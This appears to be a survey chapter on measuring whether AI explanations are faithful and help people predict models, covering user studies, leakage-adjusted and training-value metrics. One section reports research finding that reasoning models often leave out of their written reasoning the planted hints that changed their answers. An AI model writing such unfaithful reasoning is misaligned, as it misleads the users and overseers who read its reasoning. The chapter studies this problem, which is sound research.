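The highlights look the same whichever classifier is running, as with the heatmap of the bird photograph, so rewording the question cannot help. Readers' ratings can differ between the top and bottom rows, which differ in plausibility, but not between the columns. Readers who prefer the sensible words will be right about the second classifier and wrong about the first.

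This is a serious problem for anyone looking for faults, because highlighting "Friday" would reveal that the first classifier is broken. Pinto and Paquette note that an explanation with high fidelity and low plausibility is evidence of a problem with the model. A researcher who chose explanation methods by perceived fidelity would tend to discard the methods that find such problems.

Readers might work out which highlights were true if they saw the first classifier label "A wonderful film for a Friday night" as negative, or could delete "Friday" and watch the label change. They would then be judging the explanation against the classifier's behaviour, which is closer to the prediction tests that some researchers use instead of ratings.

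### Experiments with untrue explanations

Some researchers have varied the true fidelity of explanations and recorded what people believed. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked participants to find offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with a classifier's labels on the screen. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Its labels appeared with highlights of the four words that had most influenced the label, highlights of four random words, or no highlights.

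To check the highlights, the researchers gave the classifiers only the four highlighted words. With the true highlights, the classifiers gave the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72 to 77% for random words. The study had 286 valid participants, about 32 in each of the nine conditions. The table gives their average felt understanding on a five-point scale.

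| Classifier's accuracy | True highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 76% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

People rated true highlights much higher than random ones only with the 76% classifier. Self-reported trust followed the same pattern, with a significant difference between true highlights (2.6) and random ones (2.2). Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the classifier's occasional mistakes may have made people look harder at the highlights.

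The classifier's accuracy affected the ratings more than the truth of its explanations did. The classifier with 3% accuracy was the 97% classifier trained on reversed labels. It always gave the opposite answer, so it was exactly as predictable, but participants rated its predictability at about 2 out of 5 and the accurate classifier's at about 3. They seem to have been rating how often the classifier agreed with them.

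Random highlights are usually implausible as well as untrue, so this experiment could not separate the two. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), an experiment on music recommendations, has the same limitation. It varied how truthful each part of an explanation was (soundness) and how much of the system the explanation described (completeness). The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, and the least sound ones replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness.

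Seventeen people, in four groups, rated on 21-point scales whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. One group received complete but unsound explanations, yet rated them as slightly more accurate than complete. However, the three lowest combined ratings came from this group, and one member could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness. People apparently noticed that something was wrong but could not tell what. With four or five people in each group, this evidence is only suggestive.

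Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations that are plausible but untrue. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether defendants would flee or commit a crime if released on bail. The students most wanted it to consider past time in jail and past failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, and wrote rules that imitated its outputs.

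Lakkaraju and Bastani define "fidelity" as the share of cases in which an explanation's rules give the same output as the model. Fidelity in this sense can be perfect even when the explanation gives the wrong cause. They prove this with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when *x*₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation's rule is that it does so when *x*₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always match, although the model does not use *x*₁. Real features are rarely identical, but they can be strongly correlated, as postcode and race can be.

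In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three rule sets that matched its outputs in 97 to 99% of cases. The researchers told the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, then asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
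| Rules with race, gender, past jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 70% |
| Rules with past jail time and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss easily. The second group also saw something untrue, since the model did not use past jail time or missed court dates, but they distrusted it because race and gender were on the list. Participants' written reasons confirm that this mattered most to them. The question was about trust and not directly about fidelity, but the answers make sense only if participants, despite the warning, took the listed facts to be the ones the model used.

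Six more students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people judge better when they can look beyond a single explanation.

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked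 whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A person who read one of the other cases would see an argument for the answer but no sign that the professor's opinion had changed the answer. To find that out, they would need to see the same question answered without the hint. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which would further mislead a reader who takes length as a sign of care.

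Planted hints are artificial, and unfaithful reasoning is much less common in other tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened for 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

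The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they are shares of different things. The first is a share of the cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, and the second is a share of all question pairs, most of which contained nothing to make the model contradict itself. Together they suggest that written reasoning may be adequate for most ordinary questions but can't be relied on to reveal an improper influence. Rates may differ in newer models, but readers still can't tell from the text alone whether such an influence affected the answer.

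### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of things such as tides and rainbows, explain them, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were consistently lower. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and stories, probably because people can easily tell whether they know the capital of a country but not whether they have a complete explanation of tides.

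One suggested cause is that people who can name a thing's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Many AI explanations make this mistake more likely because they list the factors behind an output without describing how those factors interact.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the illusion with a model that predicted the risk of loan default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red cells raised the predicted risk and blue cells lowered it. The colours came from Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the factors the model used. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online without one. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the factors and 7 meant also knowing how individual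 values interact.

| Stage | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but by the end the ratings were lower than before the group saw any explanations. Participants had correctly answered an average of fewer than three of the eight test questions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned something but less than they thought.

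Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group, and in the online group ratings fell sharply only when people saw their scores. A researcher who wants more realistic ratings therefore needs to give participants a task and show them how they did.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the study had no group that went through every stage without explanations, and the online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, so the explanations may have added only a little to existing overconfidence. Second, a fall in ratings may not be specific to the thing being explained. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the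 illusion. People may partly be learning that explaining is hard, which would lower their ratings of good and bad explanations alike.

Other studies have found that the explanations people feel they understand best can differ from the ones they understand best when tested. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found explanations of a transparent model easier to understand than Shapley explanations, but scored higher on tests of understanding with the Shapley ones. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) suggests a reason. People understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest but had a poor grasp of what was left unstated, and missing information doesn't make an explanation feel harder to understand.

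### A scale for perceived predictability

Most questions about felt understanding are single items that a research team wrote for one study. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a more careful questionnaire for a narrower feeling, how well users think they can predict a system. They started with 60 candidate statements, based partly on interviews with 40 online workers. Six experts reviewed the statements, and 25 more workers explained in their own words what each one meant and how they had chosen their answers. Some of these workers described a neutral opinion but chose 5 out of 7, so the researchers labelled every point on the scale in words.

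The final scale has six statements, two for each of three aspects of predictability: whether users have seen enough of the system's behaviour, whether the system behaves consistently, and whether users can tell what it will do. One statement is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In a test with 200 people, scores differed between more and less predictable versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes. The three aspects correlated at about 0.9, so in practice the scale measures one thing.

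A second study, also with 200 people, used a real sentiment classifier that added up positive and negative scores for individual words. Participants saw 20 of its outputs, half of them wrong, and then predicted its outputs for new sentences. Some saw heatmaps or bar charts of each word's importance, and others saw a version of the classifier with random noise added.

The scale correlated at 0.86 with an existing questionnaire about transparency, understandability and predictability, and at 0.56 with trust. It had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many outputs people predicted correctly. Schuff and colleagues still report that the scale predicts correctness, because they found a moderate positive relationship in a statistical model that also included trust, time taken and other factors. In the same model, higher trust was associated with worse predictions. People who felt able to predict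 the classifier also tended to trust it, so the two effects may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. Either way, a researcher who has only the scale's score knows almost nothing about whether a person can predict the system.

The experimental comparisons also showed that scores did not track the accuracy of people's predictions. Heatmaps scored higher than bar charts showing the same information, but people's predictions were no more accurate. Noise made predictions much worse without changing the scores. This is odd because the scale had detected differences in predictability when the system sorted shapes. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people judged the sentiment classifier by their own reading of each sentence, whereas they had no opinion about which category a blue circle belonged in. If so, people are most likely to overrate their understanding of systems that do tasks they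 can do themselves, including many that language models do.

The scale also doesn't measure perceived fidelity, although the statement "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions" comes close. Every explanation in the second study was faithful by design, because the researchers didn't want to confuse the effect of predictability with that of a false explanation. That was sensible for a first test, but it means nobody yet knows how the scale responds to false explanations. Schuff and colleagues have not tested it on language models either.

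### Belief as a cause of reliance

Schuff and colleagues argue that perceptions are worth measuring even when they are wrong. They draw an analogy with a study of university teaching by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Test scores alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but not that students might resist them. Similarly, people may ignore a faithful explanation because they don't believe it or find it tedious, and a measure of fidelity would not reveal this.

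This is a good argument for measuring perceived fidelity, but if belief affects how much people rely on a system, a high score is desirable only when the explanation is true. It was a bad result that 88% of the law students trusted the biased bail model, but a researcher who did not know how the model worked would have recorded it as a success. Researchers therefore have to establish the true fidelity separately before they can interpret the ratings.

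People's stated beliefs about a system may also not determine how much they rely on it. Papenmeier and colleagues recorded how often participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier (97%), this happened in 36% of the possible cases when people saw true highlights, 17% when they saw random highlights and 6% when they saw none. In the questionnaire, however, people reported the most trust when there were no highlights. Each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake with that classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous. But if the pattern is real, true explanations made people more likely to follow a wrong answer even though they reported trusting the system less.

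## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the system

Because people overestimate how well they understand a system, some researchers ask them to predict what it will do. The researchers can then check each prediction, unlike a rating, against the system's actual output.

### Two kinds of prediction test

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. With the lending software, a forward question is whether it will refuse a new applicant. A counterfactual question is whether it would still refuse the applicant with seven months in the job if that person had worked there for two years. Doshi-Velez and Kim described both tests in 2017.

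Simulation accuracy, the share of correct predictions, means little by itself. A loan officer can guess that the software will refuse someone with large debts without reading any explanation. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the gain is 5 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

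normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The rise from 70% to 75% then scores 17%, because the explanation corrected a sixth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% scores 50%. This helps compare easy tasks with hard ones, but when the baseline is close to 100%, a few lucky predictions can change the score a lot.

A prediction test is better evidence of understanding than a self-report because a person can't do well just by feeling confident. It can also expose a plausible but untrue explanation. For example, the film review classifier relies on the word "Friday", but a reader who sees "dull" and "flat" highlighted will wrongly expect the label to stay the same when "Friday" is deleted.

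People can predict a system correctly without knowing what causes its outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that if two features always have the same value, an explanation that names the wrong one leads to equally good predictions. A prediction test can only detect this error if some of its questions give the two features different values. The result also depends on the reader. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a complete list of a model's internal weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything. Prediction tests also don't measure whether an explanation improves decisions.

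### Explanations that give away the answer

The simplest forward test shows people an input and its explanation and asks them to predict the system's output. Many explanations already contain that output, a problem called leakage. For example, LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each feature of an input influenced the result, usually comes with the system's predicted probability. A person who copies the answer from the explanation will predict the system perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

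An explanation can also encode the system's output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a trivial method that highlights the first word of the input when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. For a review that begins "The plot is dull", it would highlight "The" for 0 and "plot" for 1. Anyone who spotted the pattern would get every prediction right, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons.

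Genuine explanations also leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied written explanations for two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about common sense, and judging how one sentence relates to another. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. One option was "exhaustion", and the explanation was that the runners are likely to be exhausted. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on the first task and 97% on the second. This makes raw accuracy hard to interpret, though they don't consider it a fault, since a good reason often points clearly to its conclusion.

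Their leakage-adjusted score uses a small language model, T5, as the predictor. For each case, T5 predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain for a case is 1 if T5 needs the explanation to be right, −1 if the explanation turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two averages equal weight:

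adjusted score = ½ × (mean gain when leaking + mean gain when not leaking)

The adjustment can reverse a result. With one model's explanations, T5 correctly predicted 93.7% of the outputs on the sentence task, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the explanations that did not leak the output tended to lower its accuracy. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on the same task and 14.7 on the common-sense questions.

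Pruthi and colleagues object that the score is undefined when every explanation leaks, and misleadingly high when all but one do. Suppose a trivial code reveals 999 of 1,000 outputs on a yes/no task, and the predictor gets half of them right without it. The mean gain for the leaking explanations is about 0.5. The other mean comes from a single case, whose gain can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the adjusted score will be about −25, 25 or 75 points. The worthless code scores 25 points even if the last explanation makes no difference. The problem is milder when 97% of explanations leak, but each non-leaking case still counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

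In the example, the adjustment limits the benefit of leakage but doesn't remove it, because predictions that T5 copied from the explanation still count as gains in the leaking half of the score. It is safer to design the test so that copying doesn't help, for instance by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. Pruthi and colleagues do this with student models, which see explanations only during training. A counterfactual test offers some protection because the predictor already has the original output, but an explanation can still contain facts that answer the new question.

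Hase and colleagues checked their method by making the predictions themselves for 600 cases. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the answer correlated at 0.53 with T5's, but their gains for individual cases correlated at only 0.29. They also asked online workers to rate the explanations. The ratings had little relation to the gains, and their best predictor was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People may therefore rate an explanation highly because it makes the conclusion obvious, even if they could have predicted the output without it.

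### What people can predict

Early studies of prediction often used the same cases for explaining and testing, or had no baseline. Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to fix both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and tested five explanation methods on two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000.

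In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The classifier got half of the forward test inputs wrong, so participants could not do well just by giving the right answers.

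Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the system's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the census records, across both kinds of test, and a method that compared each input with a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, across both kinds of data. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 12 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. It also made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one would be significant by chance.

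The study had no group that went through the examples twice without explanations, so practice might account for some of the gains. Participants also could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. An explanation that people understood but forgot would have scored badly in the forward test.

Counterfactual questions can be difficult because an explanation may not indicate what would happen if the input changed. In one failure, the classifier labelled a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one method explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce this label. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation did not indicate what would happen without "bittersweet", so participants had little basis for predicting the new label. Participants had also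 rated how well each explanation showed the reason for an output, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

Chen and colleagues asked a similar question about explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. Chen and colleagues used language models to generate such follow-up questions and asked online workers what answer, if any, the explanation implied. They defined precision as the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers.

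Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. It then answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's next answer.

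Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, which Chen and colleagues define as people's preference for an explanation based on its factual correctness and logic. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models' behaviour more predictable. But they measured accuracy only with explanations, so it is unclear how much of the 80% was due to the explanations. Readers might have predicted many of the answers from general knowledge.

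### Language models in place of people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the predictor. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), for example, automates prediction tests for explanations that describe a model's behaviour in terms of concepts. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) suggests a reasonable standard for such substitutes: they should do better with explanations that help people than with those that don't, even if their accuracy doesn't match people's.

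Some evidence suggests that indirect measures are poor substitutes for testing whether an explanation helps people predict the system. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

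Language models gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker predictor improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison between models and people is not quite fair, because the model predictors could skip questions when they couldn't infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess. Some of the models' gain may have come from attempting more questions.

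Chen and colleagues found better agreement. On the same set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth asked what the model would say next. A language model may substitute well for a person in the first task but poorly in the second.

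The choice of test questions also affects the result. Without explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82% of the time when the change was to a word such as "all" or "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the question. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 2 points on the first kind and 4 on the second, but fell by 2 points on follow-up questions written freely by GPT-3.5. These differences are too small to rank the question types, but the baselines show that a researcher could make an explanation look useless by choosing questions people can already answer.

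### Comparing kinds of explanation

In June, the same researchers published a larger comparison that used only language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions from a reading test, each pair about a single passage. Three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered both questions with a few words from the passage, or "NA" if it did not contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's second answer, with and without an explanation of the first.

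Some explanations were the models' own reasons, written either step by step before the answer or after it. Others were attributions, which name the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. The researchers found these parts by altering pieces of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They put the results into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as fluent prose. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

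| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The attribution method found useful sentences. For Llama-3, the most influential sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. Fluency did not help, since the rewrites used the same attributions as the templates but lost most of the benefit.

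But it is unclear how much these gains reflect an understanding of the models. In the paper's formal description, the predictor sees the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and, where relevant, the explanation. If those were the full prompts, GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a passage it could not read, and any explanation that quoted the passage would help by supplying some of it.

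This would explain why the fluent rewrites did so badly. In one example, the most influential sentence states that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 of reducing heating and cooling, and patented an engine in 1805. The rewrite mentions only the 1805 patent, because that was the answer to the first question. If the second question were about 1804, the quoted sentence would contain the answer and the rewrite would not. The rewrite might still explain Llama-3's first answer just as well as the quoted sentence does.

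The ranking of sentence attributions below step-by-step reasoning also depends on which model makes the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, Llama-3's reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points, but the gain from its most influential sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9. The two predictors gave exactly the same answer in 29% of cases with sentence attributions and 53% with step-by-step reasoning.

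Hong and Roth then trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. Sentence attributions barely changed how well the student predicted the new answers (−1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points), while step-by-step reasoning improved its predictions by 15.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.3 for Mistral. Hong and Roth interpret this to mean that the two tests measure different things, since the predictor can use the explanation it is given, whereas the student has to learn from explanations in training and then predict new cases without them.

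The missing passage probably contributed as well. The student could read the passage during the test, so a sentence quoted from it added no information. If GPT-5-mini did not have the passage, the same sentence could have helped it predict much better. Rerunning the predictor with the passage in its prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### Information about the model or about the task

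A correct explanation of a task can help someone predict any competent model, because competent models often give the same answers. Researchers can swap explanations between models to test how much an explanation helps predict the particular model that wrote it. Hong and Roth found that Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama-3 by 24.0 points and predictions of two other models by 18.2 points on average.

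Those figures involve different models as targets, and some models may be easier to predict than others. It is fairer to hold the target constant:

| Model whose answers GPT-5-mini predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen2.5) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama-3), 17.4 (Qwen2.5) |
| Qwen2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama-3), 21.8 (Mistral) |

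A model's own reasoning was always the most useful, but another model's reasoning gave 79% to 98% of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question.

Mayne and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models and a cleaner test. They evaluated 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Each case was a complete description, so an explanation could not help by filling in a missing passage. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions.

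The models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). The researchers then replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. For the best three models in each family, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models.

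Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference was consistent across all five families, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the gain an outside model could provide. Reporting only the total gain would greatly overstate how much a model reveals about itself.

The average also hides serious failures. For the models with reported figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that the car would continue.

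Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently at different times cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited the normalised gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, to 78%. Its measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

### Measuring how wrong a prediction is

Researchers usually count a prediction as right or wrong, which discards information when a system has many possible outputs. Someone who predicts a chess program's second-best move probably understands it better than someone who predicts a blunder. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, tested a measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed in 2024 to take account of this:

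loss in value = the system's value for its chosen action − the system's value for the predicted action

Their system played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses and gave each square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Hamid and colleagues defined a person's loss as the absolute difference between the value of the square the system chose and the value of the square the person predicted, so a loss could never be negative. If the system chooses a square worth 60 points, a person who predicted a square worth 58 has a loss of 2, and a person who predicted one worth 10 has a loss of 50. If two squares have the same value and the system picks one arbitrarily, a person who predicted the other has a loss of 0.

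In their study, 69 people each predicted 17 moves. Of these people, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised version. The groups differed noticeably on one move when predictions were scored as right or wrong, and on six when they were scored by loss in value. The researchers traced these differences to a new display in the revised version that listed the system's five best options for its previous move. On three of the six moves, the game had continued much as before, so the old list was still a good guide and helped people predict the move. On the other three, the opponent's last move had changed the situation, and the list misled people, who chose from it significantly more often than those who had never seen it.

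Hamid and colleagues identified the six differences by looking at charts, without testing each for significance, so some could be due to chance. Loss in value also depends on the system's own estimates. If those estimates are poor, an error with a small loss in value could still lose the game. A competent system gives good moves high values, so a skilled player who ignored the explanations and chose strong moves would usually have a small loss. As with right/wrong scoring, researchers need a baseline without explanations to distinguish knowledge of the system from knowledge of the game.

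## Training value: how much explanations help a student model

Pruthi and colleagues train a second model (the student) to imitate the system (the teacher). The student sees explanations during training but not during the test, which prevents leakage. Training value is how much adding explanations to the training data improves the student.

They illustrate the idea with university admissions. An applicant who studies past applications and decisions can learn to predict whom the committee will admit. If the committee also gives informative reasons for each decision, the applicant should learn to predict better. Being told only that the committee received far too many applications would not help.

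### How the test works

Suppose the teacher is a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The test then has five steps:

1. The teacher labels a set of reviews.
2. An explanation method highlights the words in each review that supposedly led to the label.
3. The researchers train one copy of the student on the reviews and labels, and another copy on the same data plus the highlights.
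4. Both copies label new reviews without any highlights.
5. The researchers count how often each copy agrees with the teacher.

The training value is the difference between the two copies:

training value = A(student trained with explanations, teacher) − A(student trained without explanations, teacher)

Here A is simulation accuracy, the share of new reviews that the student and teacher label the same way. It doesn't depend on the correct labels, so if the teacher wrongly calls a review positive, the student must also call it positive for the review to count as a match.

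This design blocks leakage because the student sees no explanations during the test. If the positions of the highlights encode the label, that code adds nothing during training, when the student already has the labels. A student that learned to rely on the code would have no highlights to decode during the test.

An explanation that listed all the teacher's internal weights could still make the test meaningless, because a student with the same architecture could use them to copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using several kinds of student.

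### Two ways for a student to use highlights

A text classifier normally learns only from texts and labels, so the researchers tried two methods of adding the highlights to its training.

Attention regularisation acts on the student's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each word when it processes a text. The researchers add a penalty that grows as these weights depart from the highlights:

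training loss = error on the teacher's labels + λ × distance between the student's attention and the highlights

The penalty is low only when the student spreads its attention evenly over the highlighted words and gives almost none to the rest. The number λ sets how much the highlights matter compared with the labels.

In multitask learning, the student has to predict both the label and which words the explanation highlights. It uses mostly the same network for both tasks, so what it learns from one can help with the other. In principle, highlights unrelated to the label should not help the student predict it.

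### Human explanations

The researchers first used human teachers to check that student models could learn from explanations that were presumably good. The teachers had labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. The student was BERT-base, which is small by current standards, so these results are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging how well today's models learn. The table shows how often the student's labels matched the human labels.

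| What the student learned from | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Labels and highlights (multitask learning) | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Labels and highlights (attention regularisation) | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

With attention regularisation, human highlights added 6 points to the student's score with 600 reviews but only 2.9 with 1,200. With the other learning method and 600 reviews, the same highlights lowered the score by 0.3 points. In a question-answering experiment with a model as the teacher, the benefit of explanations fell from 7.9 points with 250 examples to 2.9 with 4,000, and had vanished by 16,000. A student with plenty of data can learn the same things without explanations. A training-value score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the amount of data and the learning method.

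To check that worse explanations would score lower, the researchers randomly deleted from 0% to 100% of the highlights, in steps of 10%, and trained a student on each version. Students' accuracy fell as more highlights were deleted (a correlation of −0.72). This is a reasonable first check, but it covers only explanations that are bad because information is missing. The researchers themselves call this a simple notion of quality.

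### Comparing attribution methods

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base classifier that labelled 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Seven attribution methods, which score each word's importance to an output, each highlighted the top 10% of words in every review.

The methods seldom chose the same words. Most pairs of methods overlapped by only 11% to 30%, while two random selections would overlap by 10%. The highest overlap was 49%, between two related methods, layer conductance and integrated gradients. LIME's selections overlapped with those of the other six methods by 11% to 16%, which is close to chance. A researcher choosing among these methods therefore needs a way to rank them.

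The table gives simulation accuracy for two of the students. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network, without an attention mechanism in this version. Integrated gradients measures how the output responds as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual text. The attention method highlights the words with the highest attention weights in the teacher.

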